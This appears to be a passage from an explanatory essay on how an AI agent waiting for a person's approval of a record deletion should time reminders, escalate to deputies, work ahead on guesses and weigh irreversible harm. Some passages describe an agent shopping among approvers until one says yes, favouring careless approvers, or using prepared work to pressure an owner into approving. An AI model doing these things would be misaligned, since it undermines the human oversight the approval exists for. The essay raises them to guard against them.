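The relative variation of the answered requests in the migration is 2.4, so asking again seems worthwhile under restart theory. If each new message had the same chances as the first, an agent that asked every half hour would get an answer after 23 minutes on average. Holding until then would cost $19, compared with an expected cost of $186 for the best plan that asks only once. The more often the agent asked, the lower this cost would be, because the hazard rate falls from the start.

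That conclusion is wrong because the formula assumes that attempts are independent. Wolter and Reinecke tested this assumption for downloads by requesting the same object twice in succession, and found that extreme delays often didn't recur on the second attempt. Many slow connections took three seconds or a multiple of three, because TCP at the time waited three seconds before resending a lost opening packet. Packets are often lost by chance, so a second attempt can avoid the delay. But a data owner who misses a request at 1 am because they are asleep will probably miss another at 1:30 for the same reason, so those attempts aren't independent.

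After an hour of silence in the migration, the owner is probably away or the address no longer works, so a second message would fail for the same reason. A reminder can help only if the owner could answer but hasn't, perhaps because they read the question in a meeting and forgot it. The agent may be able to find out which is more likely. If the owner has been answering other messages, a reminder is reasonable, but if their calendar shows a flight, the agent should wait until the plane has landed.

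One reminder can be worthwhile even if it rarely works. After 1.5 hours, the migration agent gains about as much as it loses by waiting a little longer. Suppose a reminder takes $5 worth of the owner's time. Since an answer saves $600, the reminder is worth sending if it raises the chance of a prompt answer by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

The best evidence that reminders speed people up comes from Microsoft. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that predicts how long a pull request should take. When one is overdue and nobody is working on it, the tool works out whether the author or a reviewer is causing the delay and reminds that person. In a nine-month trial across 147 code repositories, 12,356 pull requests ran past their predicted time, and the tool sent reminders for 8,500 of them, chosen at random. On average, the pull requests with a reminder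 closed about 60% sooner than the others. Developers marked 73% of the reminders as positive. When Microsoft extended the tool to 8,000 repositories, 84% of the pull requests with reminders closed within a week, but there was no comparison group.

Random selection makes this much stronger evidence than a record of answers that happened to follow reminders. But it doesn't show how many people answered because of a reminder who otherwise never would have. Pull requests also close when the author abandons them, so some of the faster closures may not have involved a review. The developers were employees working on their own projects, so they probably had more reason to respond than someone who gets an unexpected question from an agent.

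*It takes a researcher 3-5 hours to review a manuscript* (2021) describes an experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sándor with referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. Nearly half of the group that received cash for reviewing on time submitted their reports between the reminder email and the deadline. The reminder may have prompted them, but so may the approaching deadline and the money.

A computer can resend packets freely because an extra one does almost no harm. Even if reminders work, an agent can't send them as freely, since a needless reminder interrupts someone and may teach them to ignore the next one. Doubling the wait after each reminder is a simple way to limit this. For a task that can wait a week, it would mean seven reminders, sent after 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and 127 hours, instead of 168 hourly ones. Seven is probably still too many for most questions.

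### Duplicates and overload

Repeated requests do the most harm when the person is already overloaded, as Waymo's remote assistants were in the San Francisco blackout. If the agents running the 24 migrations all ask the same data owner a question at once, and each question takes five minutes, the owner needs two hours. If each agent also asks again every half hour until it gets an answer, the 18 still waiting after 30 minutes send a second message, 12 send another after an hour, and six send another after an hour and a half. The owner receives 60 messages instead of 24, and if each takes five minutes, the work grows from two hours to five.

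Even if the agents double the interval, reminding the owner after 30 minutes and again an hour later, they still send 24 extra messages and the work takes four hours. Each agent would do better to withdraw its remaining copies as soon as it has an answer, as clients do with hedged requests. The owner would then finish in two hours, plus the time spent noticing the reminders. The agents could also update the original question instead of sending a new message, so the owner never has more than one copy to read.

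If an agent can't withdraw a copy of a question, for example because it sent it by email, it should give all copies the same reference number. The owner can then recognise a repeat, and the agent can match a late reply to a question it has already settled. Otherwise, if the owner answers yes to both copies, the agent may carry out the action twice. Repeating a deletion does no further harm if the approval lists the exact records, because they are already gone. But if the question was "May I delete the next 500 records?", the agent could delete another 500 that nobody has checked.

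## When should the request go to someone else?

A reminder doesn't help if the person is asleep or has left the company. The agent can try *escalation*, which means passing an unanswered request to the next person in a set order. Technology companies escalate alarms about broken services, and hospitals escalate dangerous test results. Escalation takes a second person's time, and that person may know less about the question than the first.

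### How on-call teams escalate

An engineer who is *on call* has agreed to deal with faults at any hour during a shift. When monitoring software detects a fault, it *pages* the engineer, usually with an urgent alert to a phone. PagerDuty's *Escalation Policy Basics*, a guide to software that sends such alerts, describes whom the software notifies and when. It immediately notifies the first person on a list, who has a set time to acknowledge, resolve or reassign the alert. If they do none of these, the software notifies the next person, and so on down the list, skipping any level where nobody is on call. It can repeat the whole list up to nine times. After that, the problem stays assigned to the last person and the notifications stop.

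PagerDuty's *Escalation Policies* describes a typical list with three levels: an engineer from the team that maintains the service, a second engineer, and then the team's technical leaders or manager. At PagerDuty, the second engineer is whoever was first on the list the week before, because they still know about recent events. An agent could similarly ask whoever last worked with the records to act as a deputy.

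The software waits 30 minutes by default before it moves to the next level, but PagerDuty's *Being On-Call* recommends five, because someone who can't acknowledge an alert within five minutes probably isn't in a good position to deal with it. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of the company's book on running reliable services, gives typical response times of five minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. It relates these times to how much downtime each service is allowed. A service that must work 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in three months, so a single 30-minute response to an outage would exceed that limit.

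Shorter escalation intervals also have drawbacks. PagerDuty warns that a very short one doesn't make the service more reliable and can leave the first engineer anxious about missing a call and the second annoyed at having to take it.

Responding quickly also requires people to arrange their lives around being available. According to Google's *On-Call*, an engineer with a five-minute response time can't travel and must stay within arm's reach of a charged laptop with network access. Five minutes of silence from that engineer suggests that something is wrong. The data owner in the migration has made no such commitment, and the same silence from them is normal, since 72% of requests like the agent's are still unanswered after five minutes.

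### Acknowledging and answering

In PagerDuty, an acknowledgement means someone is working on the problem. It stops the escalation, but the problem stays open until someone resolves it or the alert clears.

An acknowledgement shows an agent that the address works and that someone has seen the question. This is a good reason to wait longer, but the agent still doesn't know whether to delete the records. If the owner taps "seen" and then goes into a meeting, the escalation has stopped, so nobody else will hear about the question. The agent therefore needs a second timer that starts at the acknowledgement and that only an answer can stop.

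Hospital records show that people sometimes open a request without acting on it. In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about seriously abnormal scans at an American veterans' hospital in 2007 and 2008. Clinicians opened 82% of the alerts within two weeks. After four weeks, 7.3% of the opened alerts (about 71) still had no follow-up, compared with 9.7% of the unopened ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians could also read a scan report without opening the alert, which partly explains why the two rates were so close.

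### A deputy for the migration

Suppose the data owner has a deputy who knows the records and is allowed to approve the deletion. The agent asks the owner and waits an hour. If there is no reply, it pages the deputy, which costs $40 in interrupted work. The deputy has a 0.8 probability of giving a sound answer within an hour. If that fails, the agent uses its fallback.

| Step | Chance of getting this far | Cost of the step | Average cost |
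|---|---|---|---|
| Hold for the owner's answer | 100% | Up to $50 | $20.21 |
| Page the deputy | 27.8% | $40 | $11.12 |
| Hold for the deputy's answer | 27.8% | Up to $50 | $13.90 |
| Fall back | 5.6% | $600 | $33.35 |
| Whole plan | | | $78.58 |

The plan costs at most about $79 on average, compared with $186 for the best plan without a deputy. The table includes the cost of the whole second hour, although the owner may still reply during it. Counting those replies lowers the cost to about $75, even if the deputy always takes the full hour. The figures below use this calculation.

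The exact moment of escalation matters little. Paging the deputy after 30 minutes would lower the cost to $72. Paging after five minutes, as on-call teams do, would raise it to $83 and interrupt the deputy for 72% of requests instead of 28%.

A deputy who knows less can still be useful. If the chance of a sound answer is 40% instead of 80%, the plan costs $136, and it is better than having no deputy as long as the chance is above about 7%. These figures assume that a deputy who doesn't know the answer says so. If the deputy instead replies just as often but always approves the deletion without checking, each approval carries the original 2% risk of losing $20,000, and the plan costs $157 on average. Deleting the records after an hour without asking anyone else costs less, at $131.

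If the deputy understands the records but lacks the authority to approve the deletion, the plan costs $197, which is $11 more than having no deputy. The agent should check who has authority before it interrupts anyone. A deputy without authority may still be worth messaging if they know how to reach the owner.

The $40 may be too low. Google's *Dealing with Interrupts* estimates that an engineer loses a couple of hours of productive work to a 20-minute interruption. If the deputy's time is worth $60 an hour, that is $120, which raises the cost of the plan to $97. Escalation is still clearly worthwhile here because falling back is so expensive.

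### One at a time or everyone at once

The agent could also ask the owner and the deputy at the same time. Only 6% of questions would then be open after an hour, instead of 28%. But this would cost $94 instead of $75, because the agent would interrupt the deputy every time, usually without needing to. Asking both at once becomes cheaper when holding costs more than about $120 an hour. By contrast, a hedged request to a second server takes up almost no extra capacity.

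Asking several people can also make each of them less likely to reply. PagerDuty warns that notifying too many people at once can cause confusion about who owns the problem. Google puts a single engineer on each shift, partly to avoid the *bystander effect*, in which people leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. Suppose someone who is asked alone replies with probability 0.8, so the request goes unanswered 20% of the time. If five people get the same question and each replies with probability 0.2, because they expect one of the others to do it, nobody replies 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

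Singh and colleagues found signs of this effect. The hospital's system normally alerted one clinician, but two if someone other than the patient's regular doctor had ordered the scan. The odds that nobody opened the alert were twice as high with two recipients (an odds ratio of 2.02, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 3.36), even though an alert counted as opened if either of them opened it. The odds that nobody followed it up in time were also about twice as high. The researchers suggest that each clinician may have assumed the other was responsible. When they phoned clinicians about missing follow-up, seven volunteered that it was someone else's job. But this wasn't an experiment, and the patients with two recipients already had their care split between clinicians, which could cause delays by itself.

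If the agent asks two people at once to get a faster answer, they may disagree. The agent could wait for both to reply, but that would lose the speed it wanted. If the request is to delete something, one refusal should be enough to block the deletion until the two people have talked.

Asking everyone makes more sense as a last resort. PagerDuty recommends making the whole team the third level of the escalation list, after the backup engineer. Its own operations team had needed that level only once.

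### What hospitals have measured

*Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers* (Meyer, Murphy and Singh, 2016) describes a three-stage escalation used in a randomised trial of 72 clinicians at two American health systems. Software and reviewers searched the records of the clinicians' patients for possible signs of cancer that nobody had followed up. For 369 of these patients, the researchers sent the clinician a secure email. If the record showed no follow-up a week later, they made up to three phone calls to the clinician or a nurse. If they couldn't reach anyone, they told the clinic's director.

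| Stage | Cases | Led to follow-up | Running total, share of all 369 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure email | 369 | 41 (11%) | 11.1% |
| Phone calls | 328 | 225 (69%) | 72.1% |
| Clinic director | 11 | 5 (45%) | 73.4% |

The researchers didn't assign the stages at random, and some patients would have been evaluated by then without any call, so the phone calls' large advantage over the email may be smaller than it looks. In the comparison group, where nobody sent a message, 52.2% of patients eventually got an evaluation, so the whole escalation added about 21 percentage points. Calls to nurses worked as well as calls to clinicians, which suggests that contacting a deputy who works closely with the right person can be nearly as good.

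Of the 369 patients, 98 got no follow-up. In 92 of those cases, the researchers had reached someone by phone. They went to the director only when they couldn't reach anyone, so none of these 92 cases went to the director. An agent that stops escalating as soon as someone answers the phone would also fail to escalate requests that were answered but not acted on.

Responses can be very fast when a hospital assigns people to respond. *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 53,639 laboratory results indicating life-threatening conditions at a Chinese hospital. The median time to acknowledgement was 35 seconds, and staff acknowledged about 95% within 15 minutes. However, the study included only records with an acknowledgement time, so it would have missed any result that nobody acknowledged. It also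 had no data on treatment. He, Shi and colleagues propose alerting the nurse in charge after five minutes, the attending physician after ten and the head of department after 15, but they didn't test this.

A list can also end with someone who is always available. Delgado Rodríguez, Pastor García and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of a laboratory critical risk result notification protocol*, describe a Spanish hospital whose laboratory calls the public emergency service if it can't reach an outpatient's doctor. In one year, the laboratory tried and failed to report only 14 of 5,601 critical results. They credit the emergency service with a considerable drop in failures but give no earlier figures for comparison. They also cite a finding that American laboratories gave up after an average of 20 minutes for patients in hospital and 46 minutes for outpatients.

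An owner who hasn't replied may already have acted. Davids, Zemlin and Kruger (2024), in *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting*, found that clinicians at a South African hospital viewed only 69% of critical results within 24 hours. But when the researchers checked 120 of the results viewed in that time, 82 had led to no change in treatment. They suggest that clinicians had often started treatment before the laboratory called. An agent should therefore check whether the owner has already dealt with the records before it escalates.

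### When the time limit expires

Some agent systems now have explicit rules for unanswered questions. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system in which several AI agents divide up a task and send each other requests. An agent can mark a request as needing a response before a particular decision goes ahead. The system then records the question, the intended respondent, the time limit and what to do if the time runs out. An acknowledgement shows only that the recipient has seen the message, so the request stays open until a reply linked to it arrives. Meanwhile, the agents can carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The respondents in this system are agents, but the same rules would work for people.

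If the time limit expires, the question stays open and the system never treats the missing result as accepted. It can pass the question to the waiting agent's supervisor, along with the original objective, the intended respondent and the evidence so far. The supervisor can clarify the question, give the work to another agent, or drop the requirement if it is out of date. In the migration, the deputy would get the question "May I delete these?" together with the list of suspected duplicates and the reason for asking.

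AutoSwarm also checks for circular waiting before an agent begins to wait. If the deputy couldn't open the records until the migration had finished, the agent and the deputy would wait for each other forever.

These rules are sensible, but Li and colleagues didn't test them separately. Removing supervisors' review of finished work lowered the system's success rate on 117 planning problems from 74% to 62%, but that test didn't measure how well the system handles expired waits.

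Other software can close a request that nobody has dealt with. Datadog's *Escalation Policies* describes a setting that marks an alert as resolved once the software has completed every step and repeat. If an agent took "resolved" to mean "approved", it would delete the records because nobody had replied.

### When the next person can't help

The deputy's 80% chance of answering has to hold for requests that the owner has already left unanswered for an hour. Suppose that 75 of every 100 requests arrive by day and 25 at night, when both people are asleep. The owner answers 72 of the daytime requests within the hour. The deputy would answer any daytime request but none at night, so the deputy's overall answer rate would be 75%. But 25 of the 28 requests that reach the deputy arrived at night, so the deputy can answer only three, or 11%. At that rate the plan costs about $181, hardly better than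 having no deputy.

The same problem arises whenever one cause keeps everyone on the list from answering, such as a holiday, a power failure or a broken messaging system. Google describes splitting teams between distant sites so that nobody has to work at night, which would also give an agent someone awake to ask. The agent should have a second way to reach people, particularly if it is repairing the system that carries its messages.

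Deputies can also be missing or overloaded. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a study of the US veterans' health system, describes biopsy results that went to a clinician on maternity leave, with nobody assigned to read them. In another case, a clinician covering for someone else received more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal result. If 24 migrations all escalate to the same deputy, their requests will wait in the deputy's queue instead.

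A more serious danger is that the agent may pick whoever is most likely to say yes. Suppose the records belong to separate customers, and each of five colleagues would wrongly approve the deletion with probability 0.1. If the agent keeps asking until someone approves, and the colleagues' mistakes are independent, the chance of a wrongful approval is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The agent should therefore ask the next person if a colleague doesn't answer, but stop asking if one refuses. Anyone who reopens the question should see the earlier refusal.

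An agent that learns only from reply times can unintentionally favour careless approvers. Suppose one deputy replies within the hour 95% of the time but approves everything unread, and another checks the records and gives a sound answer 60% of the time. If the agent counts every reply as sound, it will estimate a cost of $52 with the first deputy and $106 with the second. Once it includes the risk of unchecked deletions, the estimate for the first deputy rises to $149, so the second is the better choice.

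The company can fix the order of deputies in advance, based on their knowledge and authority. In PagerDuty's system, changes to the list of people to contact don't affect problems that are already open. A similar rule would stop an agent from rearranging its deputies after it has seen who is likely to object.

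## How can an agent make a late answer cost less?

An agent can ask before it needs the answer. While it waits, it can do the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, prepare for more than one reply, and keep looking for the answer itself. These steps make a late reply less harmful, though they don't make the person reply any faster.

### Asking before the answer is needed

Suppose the migration agent searches for duplicates at the start and asks the owner while it still has other records to move. Waiting costs nothing until that work runs out, because it doesn't delay the migration. The table assumes that falling back still costs $600.

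| Other work left when the agent asks | Best plan if that work ends without an answer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hold for up to 1.5 hours | $186 |
| 1 hour | Hold for up to another half-hour | $166 |
| 10 hours | Fall back at once | $85 |
| 24 hours | Fall back at once | $44 |

An hour's head start saves only $20, because replies that arrive within an hour cost little to wait for. A day's head start saves $142, because most of the slow replies arrive in that time. No head start can bring the average cost below $30, because 5% of requests never get an answer and each of those ends in a $600 fallback.

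Asking early also prevents wasted work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and gave it to the agent partway through. On one set of short tasks, they measured how often an agent succeeded at least once in three tries. When the missing piece was the goal, agents succeeded 78% of the time if they learned it a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths, compared with 40% if they never learned it. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, lost its value more slowly.

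These percentages come from only 18 combinations of task and model. In the paper's code repair results, learning the goal nine tenths of the way through raised success from 46% to 71%, which contradicts the claim in its abstract that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none.

By default, agents asked for help late or not at all. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, on average about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three and may behave differently.

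An agent can also ask too early, about something it would have found by itself a few steps later, so it has to weigh asking against searching.

### Searching, asking and working

*When Should AI Agents Ask?*, the paper with the sales report and checkout examples, gives the most complete model of this choice. Wang and colleagues divide time into periods. A task is complete when the agent has obtained the missing information and finished its independent work, the steps that don't need that information. At any moment, the agent either lacks the information and hasn't asked for it, has asked but not received an answer, or has the information.

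In each period, the agent can search its records, do one unit of independent work, or wait. The person is available with probability *a* and can answer one question per period. If a search succeeds while a question is pending, the agent withdraws the question.

The records contain the answer with probability *p*, and if they do, each search finds it with probability α. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

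q(k) = p · α · (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p · (1 − α)^k)

This falls with every failure, much as the chance of ever getting a reply falls with silence.

The model has four costs: *w* for each period that the task is unfinished, *c* for each search, κ for interrupting the person with a question, and η for the person's time in answering it. An agent with no independent work left needs two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. One tells it when to stop searching and ask. The other tells it when to stop searching after it has asked. While the person is unavailable, another search is worthwhile if

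q(k) · (η + w/a) > c

The bracket is what a successful search saves, namely the cost of answering and an average wait of 1/*a* periods.

In one of the paper's examples, *w* and η are 1, *c* is 0.1, *a* and α are 0.5, and *p* is 0.6. Once the agent has asked, it should keep searching until five searches have failed. The best time to ask depends on κ, the cost of an interruption. The agent should ask at once and search while it waits if κ is 1.5 or less, ask after three failures if κ is 8, and ask after six if κ is 60. When κ is 60, it searches for longer before asking than it would afterwards, because a success before asking also avoids the interruption.

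### Why other work can be a reason to ask sooner

An agent with plenty of other work has more reason to ask for help instead of searching for the answer itself. It can do that work while it waits for a reply, so it loses less time by waiting, whereas searching would delay the work.

Suppose a single search would settle whether the records contain the answer, and the chance that they do is 50%. Let *w* = κ = η = 1, *c* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.5. With no other work to do, searching first costs 3.1 on average and asking first costs 3.3. With one unit of other work, searching first costs 3.60 and asking first costs 3.55, so the agent should ask at once. Asking first instead of searching first raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%.

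The option to withdraw a question has a similar effect. If the agent in this example had to stop searching once it asked, it would do better to search first. Letting it withdraw the question gives a better overall result, but the person has more questions to answer. A company that judged its agents by how rarely they asked would therefore favor the worse approach.

### Several agents and one person

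When several agents rely on the same person for help, each answer delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that scoring each question based only on that question's own task, then having the person answer the highest-scoring one, does not always give the right choice.

In their example, task A is urgent, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer by searching. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. If only these two tasks share the person, answering A first leads to a slightly smaller loss, 6.10 against 6.14. If they also share the person with task C, which only the person can resolve, answering B first leads to the smaller loss, 7.36 against 7.65, because A's search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. Scores that ignored the other tasks would put A and B in the same order both times, so they would be wrong in one of the two cases. In 3,942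 random groups of three tasks, though, adding the third reversed the order of the other two only 2% of the time.

The researchers' own method, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, calculates the extra cost when each pair of tasks shares one person instead of having one each. Suppose two tasks have only their questions left, with delay costs of 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a cost of 2. The method estimates the future cost of each plan by adding these extra costs to the cost of each task alone, then picks the plan with the lowest cost.

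On 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the method's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum, and the worst case was 1.87% above it. Its average cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order. Most of that advantage comes from each agent weighing its own options properly, since a version without the sharing prices was still only 1.24% above the optimum on average. The prices matter more in large groups, and with 48 tasks they reduced the cost by about 12%.

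Wang and colleagues also had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out purchasing tasks in groups of four. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that met a delivery limit it hadn't been told. The agents made all 640 choices correctly, and the method had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other rules in one. Where the person was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, it saved 11% compared with the version without prices, but there were only ten groups and the saving varied widely among them. The person was a script that always answered correctly, so the study tests the coordination, not the quality of the questions or answers.

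### What long absences would change

In this model, once a question is no longer waiting behind others, it has the same chance of being answered in each period until it is answered, so the model leaves out long absences such as weekends. With *a* at 0.5, four periods of independent work would cover 94% of waits for a single question. Real absences would often outlast the work, and the agent would then have to hold or fall back.

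If the hazard falls, an agent may also need to resume a search that it had sensibly abandoned. In the example with the two thresholds, the agent gives up after five failed searches because a sixth would cost 0.1 and have only a 2.2% chance of success, and success would save 3 on average. If a long silence raised the expected remaining wait from two periods to ten, success would save about 11, and a sixth search would be worth its cost.

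Asking early would also become more useful. Silence doesn't delay the agent while it has independent work to do, but it still indicates whether the person is likely to be away. When that work runs out, the agent knows whether it faces a long wait, so the migration agent with ten hours of other work should fall back as soon as that work ends.

When several agents are waiting on the same owner and one gets an answer, the others learn that the owner is back and will probably be there for a while. They should have their questions ready for that moment, as Wang and colleagues suggest for people who check on their agents in sessions. The order of the answers would matter most then, because several questions would have piled up.

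### Working ahead on a guess

The agents in that model never act on a guess, but *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents do so while they wait. While a slow source such as a large model or a person prepares a reply, a fast model guesses the reply and starts the next step. If the guess is wrong, the program discards that step. In tests that included chess, online shopping and web search, up to 55% of the guesses were right, and the method cut total time by up to 20%. The migration agent could prepare two copies of the new database, one with the apparent duplicates merged and one with every record kept, and then use the copy that fits the owner's answer.

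If the guess is wrong, the agent has wasted its effort. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) weighs the two outcomes:

expected gain = P · value of the time saved − (1 − P) · cost of the wasted work

*P* is the chance that the guess is right. In the paper's example, a right guess saves 5 cents and a wrong one wastes 1.65 cents. The estimate of *P* starts at 73% and drops to 55% after two wrong guesses, but the expected gain is still 2 cents. For an agent waiting on a person, *P* has to be the chance that the answer both arrives in time and matches the guess. After an hour of silence in the migration, only about 5% of the open requests get an answer in the next half-hour, so an agent that plans to fall back by then has little reason to start preparing.

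A worse danger is that the agent gradually moves from harmless preparation into steps that depend on the answer. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecAgent, a system that guards against this by having a small model run steps that only read information and stop at the first step that would change anything. A larger model then reviews these steps and keeps the ones before the first mistake, because any later steps may rest on a false premise. On simulated airline bookings, SpecAgent matched the larger model's success rate of 86% in less than half the time. A person could do the review instead of the larger model.

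If the agent has done more than read, it needs a record of which steps relied on the guess. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) gave agents new instructions mid-task, using simulated tools. Going back only to the earliest step that conflicted with the new instructions gave results about as good as starting over, and wasted about one fifteenth as many steps.

Finished work can also pressure the person to approve it. If the owner returns to find that the agent has already built and tested a merged database, saying no seems to waste that work. The owner may approve the merge without checking the records, and the agent then loses the judgement it was waiting for. Preparing a version for each answer helps, because neither answer then wastes all the work. The agent can also ask its question before showing the work.

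### When is a provisional step safe?

A provisional step is safe only if the agent can fully undo it and the cost of doing so has a guaranteed limit. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) distinguishes this limit from the lowest possible cost of undoing an action. A low minimum is not enough, because the actual cost could be much higher. In the paper's example of a shopping agent, every action costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart is safe, because the agent can always undo it for 1. Placing an order is not safe, because if the item has shipped, the agent must return it, search again and put it back in the cart. This costs at least 12 and has no upper limit, because the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it.

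*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exactly restoring the state before an action. Someone must have saved that state in full, the agent must be allowed to write it back, and people outside must not have seen or acted on the change. A message to a customer fails the last condition even if the agent can delete it.

An undo that works now may not work after a long wait. When a colleague edited another paragraph of a file after the agent had changed it, restoring the saved file erased the colleague's work in every test. Merging the versions kept the colleague's edit and restored the original text. If the two edits were on the same line, the program left the file unchanged, including the agent's mistake.

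Many systems can't undo much of what they do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, calls rollback the rarest capability and finds that undoing effects outside the agent's own memory is rarer still. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings of 536 agent tools, 62% change nothing, 6% make changes that can be fully undone, and 21% make changes that can't be undone. These ratings may be too optimistic, because when one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, 67 moved to a more serious class and six to a less serious one.

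In the migration, the agent could hide the apparent duplicates instead of deleting them and keep a complete copy. For the first few minutes, it could restore them with almost no effort. By the next morning, a customer who couldn't log in might have opened a second account, and someone would have to merge the two by hand. The agent should therefore keep checking how hard the change would be to undo, and restore the records while that is still easy, even if the owner hasn't replied.

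## Is expected cost the right test when acting could do irreversible harm?

Deleting the apparent duplicates costs the migration agent $400 on average, $200 less than restoring the old database. An agent that compares average costs should therefore delete the records if no answer comes. Replacing $600 with $400 in the stopping rule gives a break-even hazard rate of 50/400, or 0.125 per hour. The hazard falls to that level after about 58 minutes, so the agent should hold until then and delete. This plan costs $131 on average, compared with $186 for holding 1.5 hours and then restoring the old database.

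Over 100 requests, the plan saves an average of $5,500, after subtracting the occasional unrecoverable $20,000 loss. There is a 43% chance of at least one such loss. The saving disappears if the chance of an error is 3% instead of 2%, or if the loss is $30,000.

### Judging a choice by its worst outcomes

A *tail-risk criterion* judges a choice by its worst outcomes instead of its average. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether a passenger would be happy in a self-driving car that, on average, doesn't crash. They also point out that a car designed only to avoid crashing would never leave the garage. Most tail-risk criteria fall between considering only the average and considering only the worst case.

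*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in a fixed worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Of 100 deletions, about two lose $20,000 and the rest lose nothing. The worst five therefore lose $40,000 in total, an average of $8,000. Falling back always costs $600, so its CVaR is also $600.

An older measure, *value at risk*, gives only the loss that outcomes exceed at most 5% of the time. Deletion has a value at risk of zero, because 98% of deletions lose nothing. In *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev showed how to minimise CVaR directly and argued that it is more consistent than value at risk. According to Majumdar and Pavone, international banking regulators replaced value at risk with CVaR in their 2014 guidelines on market risk.

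A *chance constraint* caps the probability of a disaster. A cap of 1% would rule out the deletion, which has a 2% chance of going wrong. The constraint treats a loss of $20,000 the same as a loss of $20 million, because it limits only the probability. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for losses that vary widely in size.

An action's *worst-case regret* is the most it could fall short of whatever would have been best in hindsight, and the rule is to choose the action for which this is smallest. Falling back wastes $600 if the records are harmless duplicates, while deleting them costs $19,400 more than falling back if they belong to separate customers, so falling back has the lower worst-case regret of the two.

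| Rule | Deleting | Falling back | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $400 | $600 | Probability and size of every loss |
| CVaR, worst 5% | $8,000 | $600 | Probability and size of the worst losses |
| 1% cap on disaster | 2%, not allowed | 0%, allowed | Probability of a disaster |
| Worst-case regret | $19,400 | $600 | Every possible loss, but no probabilities |

Only expected cost favours deletion. Worst-case regret gives full weight to absurdly unlikely outcomes, so it isn't always the safest rule, even though it doesn't rely on the doubtful 2%. If someone points out a one-in-a-billion chance that restoring the old database destroys it, at a cost of $1 million, the maximum regret from falling back becomes more than $1 million. An agent following the rule would then delete the records.

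The table compares the two actions once the agent has stopped holding. Some of these rules lead to bad decisions about waiting when applied to the whole plan. However long the agent holds, more than 5% of requests are still unanswered, so the worst 5% always include requests that end in a fallback. Those requests incur the holding cost as well as the $600. An agent that minimised this CVaR and ruled out deletion would therefore fall back at once, although holding for a while first is far cheaper on average. Minimising worst-case regret leads to the same choice, because in the worst case nobody ever answers.

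A better approach is to use a tail-risk criterion to decide whether the agent may delete the records without an answer, and expected cost to decide how long it waits. This costs an average of $55 more per request than the cheapest plan, but it removes the risk of the $20,000 loss.

### The value of keeping the records

An agent that deletes the records gives up the benefit of any answer that might still have come. The economists Arrow and Fisher studied this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the choice of whether to develop or preserve a wilderness. They argued that if people may later learn how valuable the wilderness is, they have an extra reason to preserve it now, even if they care only about average outcomes. Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year.

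The extra value is called *quasi-option value*. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the decision-maker is uncertain, can't reverse the decision and has a chance to learn more.

All three conditions hold in the migration. If the owner could never answer, holding for an hour and then deleting the records would cost $450. Because the owner might answer, holding costs $131, so the chance to learn is worth $319. But deleting the records at once would cost $400, so holding saves only $269. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, draws the same distinction between the value of learning while an option stays open and the net value of keeping it open.

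The stopping rule already includes the whole $269, because it compares the chance of an answer with the cost of holding. An agent that added a separate bonus for keeping its options open would count the value of the owner's answer twice and wait too long.

But the rule includes only the chance that the owner answers, and the agent may learn the truth in other ways. A customer might log in to one of the apparent duplicates, or an invoice might show that two similar names belong to different companies. Suppose such events settle the question at a constant rate of 0.05 per hour. The agent should add this to the owner's hazard rate and delete the records only when the total falls to 0.125 per hour, which happens after about five hours instead of 58 minutes. If the other events alone settled the question at a rate above 0.125 per hour, the agent should never delete the records without confirmation.

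The rule also counts the outcome as final once the agent stops holding. A deletion is final, but after a fallback the records still exist and the owner may answer on Thursday. If that answer would save work when someone redoes the migration, falling back actually costs less than $600.

### The case for expected cost

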